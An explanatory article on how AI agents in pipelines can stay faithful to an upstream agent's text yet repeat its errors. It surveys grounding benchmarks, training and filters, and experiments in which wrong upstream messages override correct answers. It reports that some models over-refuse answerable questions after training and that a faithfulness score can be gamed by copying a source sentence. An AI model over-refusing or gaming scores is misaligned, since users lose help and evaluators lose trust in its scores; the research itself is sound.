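# Faithfulness to Source and Truth When AI Agents Build on Other Agents' Outputs

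## Faithfulness and truth in a chain of agents

An AI system's claim is faithful if it agrees with the system's source text, and true if it agrees with the world. In everyday use, faithful claims are usually true, because the source is a document that somebody has reason to rely on. They can more easily be false when AI systems work in chains, each using the previous one's output as its source. A system that keeps strictly to its source will then repeat the source's errors, and can pass every test of faithfulness while doing so.

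### Agents, pipelines and handoffs

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a large body of text, that produces text in reply to text. An agent is a language model that has a task, and often tools such as a search engine or a database, and that acts or writes with some independence. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic defined agents more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", a definition the software developer Simon Willison quoted on a blog.

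In a pipeline, some agents use other agents' outputs as their inputs. The upstream agent produces an output, the downstream agent receives it, and the point where it passes between them is called a handoff. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) compares a pipeline to an assembly line, where skilled workers make decisions at their own stations but the overall flow is designed in advance. One pipeline might extract data from documents, validate the data and load them into a database; another might draft marketing copy and then translate it. Splitting the work can improve accuracy because each agent concentrates on one task. It also slows the run because each stage waits for the one before, and Anthropic advises developers to try a single agent first.

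OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses "handoff" more narrowly, for cases where a specialist agent takes control of a conversation. It does not use the word when a managing agent calls a specialist as a tool, say to summarize a text, and remains responsible for the reply. This distinction matters for deciding which agent answers the user. The wider sense, which includes tool calls, is more useful for tracing errors, because a summary returned by a tool can contain a wrong number just as a message between peer agents can.

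"Deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations, are a common kind of pipeline. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, describe the usual layout. A searcher compresses web pages into summaries and snippets, a researcher turns those into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report. They compare this process to a game of telephone. The orchestrator can write about a web page having received only a note on a summary of that page.

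### Stored knowledge and grounding

A language model can answer many questions without a document because training stores a good deal of information in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Research papers call this stored knowledge "parametric knowledge". Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, points out that it can be incomplete or outdated, and that it is difficult to correct without expensive retraining. If a user asks for a company's costs this year, the model may have no stored figure and still produce a plausible one.

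Developers respond by giving the model relevant text and having it base its answers on that text. Google Cloud defines grounding as the ability to connect a model's output to verifiable sources of information. Its documentation lists three benefits: the model invents less, its responses are anchored to the developer's own data sources, and people can audit the answers by following links to the sources. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers, recommends explicitly telling the model to use only the documents provided and not its general knowledge. It also suggests having the model look for a supporting quotation for each claim and retract any claim that has none. Such an instruction is a grounding constraint. Training objectives and automatic filters can impose the same limit, and researchers define and score it in several competing ways.

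All of this is meant to stop models from making things up. It assumes that the supplied text is right, or at least a better guide than the model's memory. That assumption is reasonable for a company filing, a contract or a medical record, but less obviously so for a paragraph that another model wrote a few seconds earlier.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's filing gives costs of $50 million last year and $60 million this year. An upstream agent summarizes the filing in a short note that gives last year's costs correctly but this year's as $66 million. The downstream agent receives only the note, with instructions to use no other source. It reports that costs rose 32%, when they rose 20%.

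The downstream agent has made no mistake of its own. Its arithmetic is correct, both of its figures come from the note, and a rise from $50 million to $66 million is as believable as a rise to $60 million. Yet the error has grown, because the cost figure was 10% too high, while the growth rate is 32% instead of 20%, which is 60% too high. The error is also now in a percentage rather than a dollar amount. If the final report gives only the percentage, a reader has to go back to the filing and redo the division to find the error.

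*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes how an error can grow in a pipeline of a Researcher, an Analyst, a Writer and a Reviewer, each of which receives only its predecessor's text. The paper's illustration starts with a cost of goods sold of $71.2 billion, when the correct figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst computes an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, and the Writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer has no source documents, so it can check only whether the text is internally consistent, and it approves the text. Errors can spread this way even when every agent follows its instructions, though how often they do has to be measured.

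In the smaller example, where the note gives $50 million and $66 million, any claim in the downstream agent's report falls into one of four cases:

| Case | Claim in the final report | Agrees with the note? | Agrees with the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and true | Costs last year were $50 million | Yes | Yes |
| Faithful and false | Costs rose 32%, to $66 million | Yes | No |
| Unfaithful and true | Costs rose 20%, to $60 million (the agent silently substitutes the right figure) | No | Yes |
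| Unfaithful and false | Costs rose 40%, to $70 million | No | No |

A single report can mix these cases, so it makes sense to judge claims one at a time. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) does this for answers about city neighbourhoods, labelling each claim once by origin (the supplied text or the model's training) and once by correctness. A correctness score alone could not distinguish a model that used the supplied text from one that ignored it and happened to be right.

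The silent substitution in the third row may have come from the model's training data, which could have included the filing or a news story about it. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text. Readers of that answer are better off, but the habit is hard to recommend in general because the same agent may at another time replace a correct figure with a stale one from memory. Even when the substitution is right, the final report disagrees with the note for no visible reason, so a person comparing the two would probably conclude that the downstream agent had made a mistake. The agent could instead give the note's figure and say that it conflicts with another one. It is harder to say when an agent should do this, since a conflict does not by itself show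 which figure is wrong.

Some of the literature on faithfulness leaves out outputs that are faithful but false. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) use a patient's record to explain the two standards, but they list only three of the four combinations and omit this one. (Their example of a factual but unfaithful output is also a little generous. It names amoxicillin where the record has only "antibiotics"; amoxicillin is a common treatment for pneumonia, but nothing in the record shows that this patient took it.) *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), which sets out a scheme for labelling summaries, states the underlying assumption that the source document and knowledge of the world do not contradict each other. Under that assumption, a claim that follows from the document cannot conflict with known facts, so the faithful but false case cannot arise. This simplification seems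 fine for people labelling summaries, but the assumption does not hold for the note with the $66 million.

### Two senses of hallucination

The usual word for what grounding is meant to prevent is "hallucination", and it has two senses that give opposite verdicts on the example.

In the older sense, a hallucination is text that the input does not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applies it to any part of a summary that the input document does not support, even if that part is true. One example is a summary that correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never mentions the year. Maynez and colleagues call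 such correct additions factual hallucinations.

Liu and colleagues recount that as models grew more capable, "hallucination" came to include fluent statements that are false of the world, whether or not there was a document to be faithful to. Both senses are still used. Google Cloud describes hallucinations as content that "isn't factual", while Anthropic includes both senses, describing text that is "factually incorrect or inconsistent with the given context". The 32% rise is a hallucination only in the sense of being false of the world, and the silently corrected 20% is one only in the sense of being unsupported by the input.

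Papers often divide hallucinations in the older sense into intrinsic ones, which contradict the input, and extrinsic ones, which add something the input cannot confirm. Changing the input's $66 million to $60 million would be intrinsic, and adding the year 2016 would be extrinsic. *The Map of Misbelief*, however, uses "extrinsic" for gaps in the model's own knowledge.

Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers on whether a true addition is a fault. They themselves accepted additions that make a better summary, provided the result is factual given the document and background knowledge. Duong and colleagues lean towards treating such additions as faults, with medical transcription as their example, where the output has to reflect the record without distortion. The disagreement seems to depend on whether the reader wants an account of the document or of the world. This is awkward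 in a pipeline, because the person who reads the final report on costs presumably wants to know about the company, while the grounding constraint holds the downstream agent to an account of the note.

Liu and colleagues propose to settle such questions by having researchers state the assumptions behind each evaluation. They argue that every definition of hallucination presupposes a "reference world", meaning whatever counts as true for the task, and a rule for which source prevails when sources conflict. Suppose a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher may call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering may not. The proposal explains how a model could improve on tests of faithful summarizing and get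 worse on tests of factual accuracy, with both results correct, but it leaves open which reference world to choose.

### Immediate input, original source and world

A pipeline needs three reference points instead of two. A claim can agree with the immediate input (the text the agent received), the original source (the document, dataset or measurement the first agent worked from), or the world. In the example, these are the note, the filing and what the company actually spent.

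When one model summarizes one filing, its immediate input is the original source, so faithfulness leads to truth as long as the filing is right. When an agent works from another agent's output, the filing must be right and the immediate input must also match it on the point in question. Every earlier handoff must therefore have preserved that point, and an agent that sees only its own input cannot check whether that happened.

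Going back to the company's filing corrects the upstream agent's error, but the filing may itself be wrong. Suppose the company later restates this year's costs as $62 million, making the true rise 24%. An agent working from an accurate copy of the old filing would report 20%, which matches both its input and the original source but is still wrong.

Formal definitions for pipelines do not always distinguish the immediate input from the original source. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a factuality error as a claim that contradicts an external reference, such as the known correct answer. In tasks that call for answers grounded in the available evidence, it defines a faithfulness error as a claim that this evidence contradicts or fails to support. The evidence explicitly includes messages from upstream agents. By these definitions, the agent that reports 32% commits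 only a factuality error, and the agent that silently writes 20% commits only a faithfulness error.

The right comparison depends on what someone wants to find out. The standard check on a cited report compares its sentences with the source documents. Hirsch and colleagues instead compare each agent's output with that agent's own inputs, which they assume are faithful to the sources. That assumption is sound for their aim of finding the agent that introduced a mistake. With it, they attribute the mistaken $66 million figure to the upstream agent alone. However, passing this check is not evidence that the downstream agent's report is correct.

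*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, uses the category "Cascade Error" for work that is reasonable given an inherited result that was already wrong. The label applies only if the current step adds no obvious new error and would probably be correct, or nearly correct, if the inherited result were fixed. The 32% qualifies because the same division gives 20% when 66 is replaced with 60. *Maat* (2026) describes commercial examples in which an invented discount leads to an incorrect invoice, and a wrong insurance amount leads to a payout that the contract does not allow, accompanied by a formal explanation.

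Part of the trouble is how agent software labels the information it passes along. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that common frameworks conflate how information arrived with why anyone should believe it. When an agent calls a tool, the software records the result as an observation, whether the tool queried a database or asked another language model for its opinion. They propose that the software mark the difference and count only readings of the world, and computations on those readings, as observations. Their argument is about design and includes no measurements. It goes rather far in treating better models as no help, since a more careful upstream agent in the example would write $66 million less often. But they seem right that the form of a message gives no reason to believe its content. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation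 in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) adds that when claims travel without their original source, inherited content becomes hard to tell from new content. The downstream agent in the example cannot tell whether the $66 million came from the filing, the upstream agent's stored knowledge or a copying error.

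## How grounding is defined, trained and scored

Researchers score grounding by comparing a model's claims with the source it received. Most do not score whether the source is right, and several explain why.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a standard that Google's later grounding benchmark builds on. A statement s, made at time t, is attributable to a set of passages P that the system offers in support if an ordinary listener would agree, with whatever level of confidence the evaluators choose, that "According to P, s". The time matters because a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" means something different each year.

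In the main example, the passage gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968, but it never gives his age. It is still fair to say that, according to the passage, he was 25 when the album came out, so the test allows some reasoning, including arithmetic. If the system says only "He was 25 years old", raters first use the conversation to work out who "he" is and which moment the sentence refers to, then test the fuller sentence.

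The result would be the same if the passage had the wrong year of birth. Rashkin and colleagues explicitly avoid judging whether a statement is factual, which they say would take a complementary measure, such as one of source quality. They assume that the source is a reference, and that a real system may select its sources for trustworthiness. This approach is sensible as long as someone checks the sources separately.

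### Faithful and factual in summarization research

Researchers studying summaries had already drawn this distinction. Maynez and colleagues had raters check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, first for faithfulness to the article and then for truth. The four systems they tested added or distorted something in 73% to 79% of their summaries. The journalists did so in 77% of theirs, mostly by adding background that was presumably true, so a low faithfulness score did not necessarily mean a bad summary. Of the best system's summaries, 26.9% were faithful and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true.

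Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that roughly half of the unsupported details they checked were true. They labelled individual names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries by BART, which was then one of the best summarization models. About 15.5% of these items were true but had no support in the article, and another 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. Maynez and colleagues, by contrast, had judged over 90% of their best system's hallucinations to be wrong. The gap is probably due partly to the better model and partly to the unit of scoring, since one wrong name is enough to make a whole summary false.

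Neither study looked for claims that were faithful to the source but false. Maynez and colleagues counted every faithful summary as factual without a separate factuality check. They also told raters to treat anything that contradicted the article as not factual, so a summary that corrected an error in a BBC article would have failed both checks. Cao and colleagues consulted outside sources only for items that the article did not support.

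Maynez and colleagues also trained a classifier to score summaries automatically by estimating whether the article entails the summary, meaning that the summary must be true if the article is. Its scores correlated at 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness and at 0.26 with judgments of factual accuracy. They warned that a system could easily game such a score by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails.

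### FACTS Grounding

Google's benchmark guards against that sort of gaming by keeping half of its 1,719 tasks private (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). Each task consists of a document from the web, a user's request and an instruction to answer from the document alone. The documents cover fields such as finance, medicine and law. Jacovi and colleagues describe quality checks on the instructions, the requests and the legibility of the text, but do not mention checking whether the documents are accurate.

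The model under test writes a long response, and other language models judge it in two stages. The judges first decide whether the response addresses the request. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The judges disqualify this response because it doesn't help the user, even though the document supports it.

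The judges then compare the response with the document. The response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. The final score is the share of responses that pass, averaged over the judges. Jacovi and colleagues state that the model must not bring in outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document. Yet they call the result a "factuality score" and label a passing response "accurate", terms that readers could easily take to mean true rather than supported by the document.

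Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the tasks and replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They compared these judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The precision and recall they report imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of the ungrounded responses and GPT-5 about a third. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrongly failed 17% of the grounded responses, and GPT-5 wrongly failed 27%. Averages over many responses may still rank models reasonably well, but a single verdict is weak evidence of whether that response is grounded.

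Their December 2025 results also include a test of closed-book knowledge, in which models answer 2,104 factual questions from memory. Grounding and knowledge do not move together:

| Model | Grounding score (%) | Closed-book accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, closed-book accuracy rose by 13 points and the grounding score fell by 5. Both changes are larger than the margins of error, which are about two points on each score. These results don't establish that a model with more knowledge relies less on its documents, because the two models differ in many other ways and a response can also fail by not addressing the request. GPT-5 and o3 had similar closed-book scores, but their grounding scores were 33 points apart. These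 models are about a year old or older, so the figures are better evidence about the two measures than about current systems.

### Tests with false documents

If a document is accurate, a correct answer may have come from the document or from the model's memory. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, separate the two by using false documents. To build their dataset, Fakepedia, they took facts that an older model could recall, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and changed one element to produce 21,308 false statements. A language model then wrote paragraphs implying these statements, for example that the tower is in Rome. Each question offers the false answer from the paragraph and the true one, and the false answer is scored as correct.

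The resulting rankings look odd if you expect a score to reflect truth. Mistral 7B, a small model, chose the paragraph's answer 92% of the time when told to rely only on the text, and 90% of the time without that instruction. GPT-4 Turbo did so 28% of the time with the instruction and 1% without it. The 28% is a failure to follow the instruction. The 1% is harder to call a failure, because nobody had told the model to rely on the paragraph and it chose the true answer almost every time.

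*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) uses longer documents and school science questions. For each of about a thousand questions, a language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer, such as that wood is magnetic. The tested model must answer only from those paragraphs. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly with no document. With the false document, it gave the required false answer 47.5% of the time. People given a sample of the same documents found that answer 95% of the time, so the text was clear.

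Another part of the benchmark combines two passages that support different answers, and the model should reply "conflict". The GPT-4 models averaged 89% on this part. A model earns credit here for noticing that its sources disagree with each other, but in the false-document part it has no equivalent way to earn credit for noticing that the source disagrees with common knowledge. When Ming and colleagues told models to look for conflicts in ordinary, consistent documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%.

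Other evaluators have adopted this way of scoring. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for hallucination, includes the test on the grounds that models should be able to give answers that are consistent with the context even if they are factually wrong. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, also marks an answer correct if it strictly follows the false premise. A developer who reads only the total score might not realise that part of it rewards false answers.

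All of these tests ask questions, which a model can try to answer from memory. Agents in a pipeline often do other tasks, such as turning findings into prose. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested whether models do this less faithfully when the findings are false. They gave nine open-weight models short structured facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, along with altered and fictional versions, and had the models write them out as sentences in four languages. False input lowered faithfulness by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5.

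This result depends on which model does the judging. The drop was 0.05 when judged by Kimi K3, which agreed fairly well with human raters, and 0.18 when judged by DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which agreed with them much less. It is also unclear how often the models recognised the false input, since even the best of them sorted only 54% of inputs correctly as factual, altered or fictional. However, the largest models were almost as faithful to inputs they had classified as false (4.92) as to those they had classified as true (4.94). Only the smallest models did clearly worse on inputs they had classified as false. On this evidence, an agent that has to write up a wrong figure will usually do so faithfully, whether or not it could have recognised the error.

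### Refusals and paired questions

A model can also avoid unsupported claims by declining to answer. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, planted invented facts in a long text made from Balzac's novels and questioned four models about them. In half of the runs, they told the models to admit not knowing if the answer was not in the text. With this instruction, ChatGPT-5-mini's faithfulness score, which measures the absence of fabrication, rose from 74.1% to 89.8%, but its success at finding facts in the text fell from 96.4% to 90.3%. With the longest text it could accept, the drop was from 89% to 72%. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute the loss to excessive refusals.

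Of the other three models, DeepSeek-v3.2-chat gained 4.5 points of faithfulness and lost less than one point in finding facts, while Gemini-2.5-flash and Claude-4.5-haiku hardly changed. When anti-hallucination instructions raise faithfulness, the gain therefore does not always come from refusals, but the faithfulness score alone cannot show whether it did.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, ask a model each question twice, once with a document that contains the key fact and once with a version that omits it. The model earns full marks only if it answers correctly when the fact is present and declines to answer when it is missing. Of the 39 models tested, 35 answered when the fact was missing clearly more often than they declined when it was present. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct was an exception, declining 88% of the time when the fact was missing, the best average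 of all the models, but also 48% of the time when it was present. It handled both versions correctly for only 32% of questions.

Pairing detects models that refuse too often, but the score still doesn't measure whether answers are true. If the document lacks the key fact and the model answers correctly from memory, Zhang and colleagues call this "internal knowledge leakage" and count it as an error. They count an invented answer as the same error, though the difference would matter a good deal to someone relying on the answer.

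### Training for faithfulness

Developers can turn scores like these into training objectives. Zhang and colleagues list approaches including fine-tuning on answers based on supplied documents, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring answers more likely. They used reinforcement learning themselves. If the document contained the key fact, a correct answer scored +1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1. If the fact was missing, a refusal scored +1 and any answer scored −1, even if it was true.

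Four small models, of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, were trained on pairs built from ordinary factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got both halves of a pair right for 30% of one set of questions before training and 61% afterwards, so the method worked as intended.

Training also made the models more likely to give a false document's answer, although the training pairs came from sources of ordinary factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the false answer 30% of the time before training and 47% afterwards. The rate rose from 18% to 46% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but by only 2 and 4 points for two Qwen3 models. It seems a model can learn to follow false documents from practice on true ones. This is not very surprising, because the reward does not distinguish documents that deserve trust from those that don't.

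In one variant of the training, all the answerable questions needed several facts and all the unanswerable ones needed only one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then refused 62% of the single-fact questions that it could have answered from the document. It had apparently learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking whether the document contained the answer. A developer who tested the model only on questions with the same pattern would probably have missed this.

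### Filters in deployed systems

Companies also sell grounding scores as a check on live output. Bedrock, a service for running language models from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, includes a filter that does this. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the filter needs a reference source and the user's query. It scores whether the response is grounded in the reference and relevant to the query. At launch, AWS described the grounding score as confidence that the information is factually correct "based on the information provided in the reference source", as quoted by The Stack, a technology news site. If the score falls below a threshold the developer sets, the filter can flag or reject the response.

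The result therefore depends on which text the developer supplies as the reference. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, a guide for multi-agent systems, recommends running the check before an agent's output enters shared memory. It warns that a made-up fact stored there "becomes ground truth for every agent that reads it next". For important outputs, it also recommends having a second model compare the output with the original context. This is good advice if the reference is the document that the first agent worked from. But if a developer runs the same filter later in the chain, with an upstream agent's note as the reference, a response will score higher for repeating an error in the note.

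### The measures applied to the cost example

The downstream agent that received a note with $66 million instead of $60 million reported that costs rose 32%. The table applies each method to that answer and to the true answer, using the note as the source.

| Method | "Costs rose 32%" (false) | "Costs rose 20%" (true) |
|---|---|---|
| "According to" test | Attributable to the note | Not attributable |
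| FACTS Grounding rule | Grounded | Unsupported, so the whole response fails |
| Tests with false documents | The required answer | Wrong |
| Reward used by Zhang and colleagues | +1 | 0 |
| Grounding filter | Should pass | Should be flagged |

(The FACTS row applies the benchmark's rule to a case it would not normally include, because Jacovi and colleagues avoided tasks that need mathematics.)

In a third possible answer, the agent reports the 32% and adds that the company's filing lists this year's costs as $60 million. This answer is the most useful of the three, but it fails under the FACTS rule because the note does not support the added claim. A vaguer warning that the agent could not confirm the note's figures might pass, because it brings in no outside facts. Strict scoring of this kind could therefore discourage the warnings that would help readers most.

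These benchmarks can reasonably score answers against a document because users often want to know exactly what it says. One request in FACTS Grounding is "What did the first circuit conclude?", and the right reply is what the document reports about that court's decision, even if the court was mistaken. A lawyer asking about a contract likewise needs its terms rather than a model's idea of what such contracts usually contain.

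The false documents are used to test whether a document can change a model's answer. Monea and colleagues point out that a document can correct a model's outdated knowledge only if it can override that knowledge. A model that rejected every document that conflicted with its memory would reject corrections along with errors. A false document works as well for this test as one reporting a new discovery, and it is much easier to produce.

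Separate scores also make faults easier to locate. If a report is wrong but its grounding score is high, the developer knows to check the source. A single score for truth would mix source errors with grounding errors. Some newer methods score a model's accuracy under both right and wrong inputs, which suits agents that have some way to tell which inputs are right.

These arguments justify using grounding scores to measure one ability, but they give weaker reason to trust a pipeline. Rashkin and colleagues assumed that the source was a reference whose quality somebody could judge separately. In the cost example, judging the source would mean comparing the note with the filing, which the downstream agent does not have.

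## How a wrong message displaces a correct answer

Experiments from 2026 suggest that an agent that can work out the right answer from its own evidence will sometimes drop it for a wrong one in a message. In the cost example, giving the downstream agent the filing as well as the note may therefore not reliably prevent the error, even though the agent could find the correct $60 million in the filing.

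### The experiment

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied single handoffs. An upstream agent drafts an answer and explains it. The downstream agent, or receiver, gets the draft and its own evidence, such as relevant passages or a database's layout, and gives the final answer. Most of the errors in the drafts are the upstream model's own mistakes, whereas other experiments plant corrupted reports in the work of delegated agents.

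The 750 tasks come from five benchmarks. BIRD tests writing database queries. HotpotQA, LBMusique and 2WikiMultihopQA test answering questions that require combining facts from several passages, and DROP tests reading comprehension. Gong and colleagues kept the evidence fixed and either replaced the message with a placeholder, showed it as written, or reversed its conclusion. The receiving models were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus.

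GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, also wrote the messages in the main experiment. It was wrong on 13% of the 2WikiMultihopQA tasks and 61% of the BIRD tasks, so a stronger upstream agent would make fewer errors to pass on. The receivers had ideal evidence and gave short, easily checked answers, so the rates could be quite different with poor search results or long reports.

### Message value

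Gong and colleagues define the value of a message as the receiver's accuracy with the message minus its accuracy without it. In theory, this value should never be negative if the receiver can ignore the message.

The argument goes back to David Blackwell and Ronald Howard's work on the value of information. Let u(a) be 1 if answer a is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without a message, the receiver does best by choosing the answer with the highest expected score, max E[u(a)]. With a message, it can choose the best answer for each message m it might receive, which gives an expected score of E[max E[u(a) | m]]. The second score cannot be lower than the first, because the receiver can always ignore the message and give the same answer it would have given without it.

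This guarantee holds on average and not for every task. If a receiver is right 80% of the time alone and the upstream agent is right 95% of the time, it is sensible to follow the upstream agent, even though this will cost the receiver a few correct answers. Some lost answers are therefore compatible with good judgment, but a lower average accuracy is not. (The guarantee can also fail if the sender has aims of its own. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) shows that extra information can then leave a receiver worse off. The upstream agents here had no stake in misleading anyone.)

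With GPT-4o-mini as the receiver, accuracy was as follows:

| Benchmark | Neither (%) | Evidence only (%) | Message only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 33.1 | 72.9 | 67.4 | 67.2 |
| LBMusique | 14.6 | 46.2 | 52.5 | 53.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.7 | 52.4 | 72.3 | 74.1 |
| DROP | 14.2 | 63.6 | 86.0 | 86.8 |
| BIRD | 4.7 | 38.7 | 31.3 | 40.0 |

On HotpotQA, adding the message lowered accuracy with the evidence from 72.9% to 67.2%. Without a message, the evidence raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 27 to 49 points, but when the model had a colleague's draft as the message, the evidence made a difference of less than 2 points on every benchmark except BIRD.

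Over all 25 combinations of receiver and benchmark, the average value of a message to a receiver with evidence was −0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. But in the 20 combinations without DROP, the value was significantly negative in 13 and significantly positive in four. Six of the 13 losses remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

### Answers lost and gained

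Gong and colleagues count a task as solvable if the receiver answers it correctly from the evidence alone in at least two of three runs. After seeing the message, the receivers got 297 of the 2,667 solvable tasks (11.1%) wrong. The rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-4o-mini on 2WikiMultihopQA to 32% for Kimi-K2.6 on BIRD.

Messages also rescued answers that the receiver would have got wrong. The totals for the four benchmarks other than DROP show both effects:

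| Receiver | Right alone, wrong with message | Wrong alone, right with message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 361 | 74 of 269 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50 of 388 | 72 of 242 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76 of 455 | 27 of 175 |
| GLM-5 | 54 of 483 | 12 of 147 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 51 of 497 | 17 of 133 |
| Total | 274 of 2,184 | 202 of 966 |

The two receivers that solved the fewest tasks on their own had a net gain, and the other three had a net loss. This is roughly what you would expect when GPT-4o-mini advises models that are better at these tasks. When stronger models wrote the messages, the average value of the messages was never negative in the combinations tested, although the receivers still lost some correct answers.

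The 11.1% figure understates the danger of a wrong message because it includes tasks where the message was right. A better measure is the override rate, or how often a wrong message replaces an answer that the receiver gets right without it. In one HotpotQA test, wrong messages replaced 17 of 64 correct answers for GPT-4o-mini, 10 of 64 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3 of 70 for Kimi-K2.6. On BIRD, they replaced 11 of 17 for GPT-4o-mini, even though the prompt included a warning that the draft might be wrong.

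The receivers mostly copied the wrong answer from the message. Gong and colleagues examined 82 cases in which a receiver replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and in 77 of them (94%) the new answer matched the one in the message. If the message had merely confused the receivers, their wrong answers would have varied more. Even with only five plausible wrong answers per question, they would have matched the message about 20% of the time by chance.

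A message with a wrong conclusion can still be useful. As the upstream agent, Kimi-K2.6 gave wrong answers to 87 LBMusique questions. Its messages lowered the receiver's accuracy by 23 points on the 18 questions that the receiver could solve alone, but raised it by 19 points on the other 69. In most cases where the message helped, the right answer appeared in Kimi's reasoning, and the receiver picked it out.

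### What the controls exclude

These results could have several explanations besides the content of the message, and Gong and colleagues tested them in turn.

Distraction from extra text would not by itself explain how messages change the receiver's accuracy. To test this, the researchers had another model rewrite each message to argue for the opposite conclusion, keeping the format and much of the cited evidence. On HotpotQA tasks where the original message was right, accuracy was 90.8% with no message, 96.0% with the original and 57.0% with the reversed version. Corrupting a right conclusion lowered accuracy in all 11 combinations they tested, and correcting a wrong one raised it in all 11.

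The rewriting changed both the reasoning and the conclusion, so a second test changed only the final answer and at most one sentence, while the rest of the message still supported the right answer. GPT-4o-mini still lost 12 of 48 correct answers on LBMusique and 9 of 81 on HotpotQA, and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost similar shares. Kimi-K2.6 lost only 5 of 132 across both benchmarks, and on BIRD the three models combined lost 1 of 113. A wrong conclusion alone can therefore sway some models on some tasks, and supporting arguments make it more persuasive.

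Deference to a teammate does not seem to explain the lost answers. On the 64 HotpotQA tasks mentioned above, GPT-4o-mini lost 17 answers when the prompt attributed the message to a teammate, 16 when it attributed it to an "unverified tool", and 18 when it named no source. With the message hidden, it lost one. It still lost 16 when told that the evidence took precedence over the draft. Romanchuk and Bondar propose that software should mark which inputs count as observations. Such a mark could govern what the software does with a message but, given these results, telling the model about it may achieve little.

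Gong and colleagues tested whether the message has an advantage because the receiver reads it before forming a view. They had the receiver answer from the evidence first, recorded that answer, and then showed the message. Wrong messages did about as much damage as before.

Finally, the act of reviewing does not by itself explain why receivers drop correct answers after reading a wrong message. In a matched test on HotpotQA, the receiver reviewed its answer once with the message and once with a placeholder. On tasks where the upstream answer was wrong, three receivers together had 47 answers that were right with the placeholder but wrong with the message, and 5 that were wrong with the placeholder but right with the message.

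### Reasoning step by step

Reasoning step by step before answering did not reliably stop models from following the wrong message. On LBMusique, Kimi-K2.6 followed it in 14 of 15 eligible cases without reasoning and 10 of 18 with it, while GPT-4o-mini followed it in 9 of 9 both times. The paper's main text and appendix describe the HotpotQA results differently, but neither shows a reliable improvement. In the appendix, the rate at which GPT-5.4 followed the wrong message rises from 15% to 32% with reasoning.

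Reasoning worked much better against errors the researchers had planted. On HotpotQA, it cut DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of following them from 45% to 9%, and Kimi-K2.6's from 15% to 1%. A developer who tests a pipeline only with planted errors could easily overrate reasoning as a defence.

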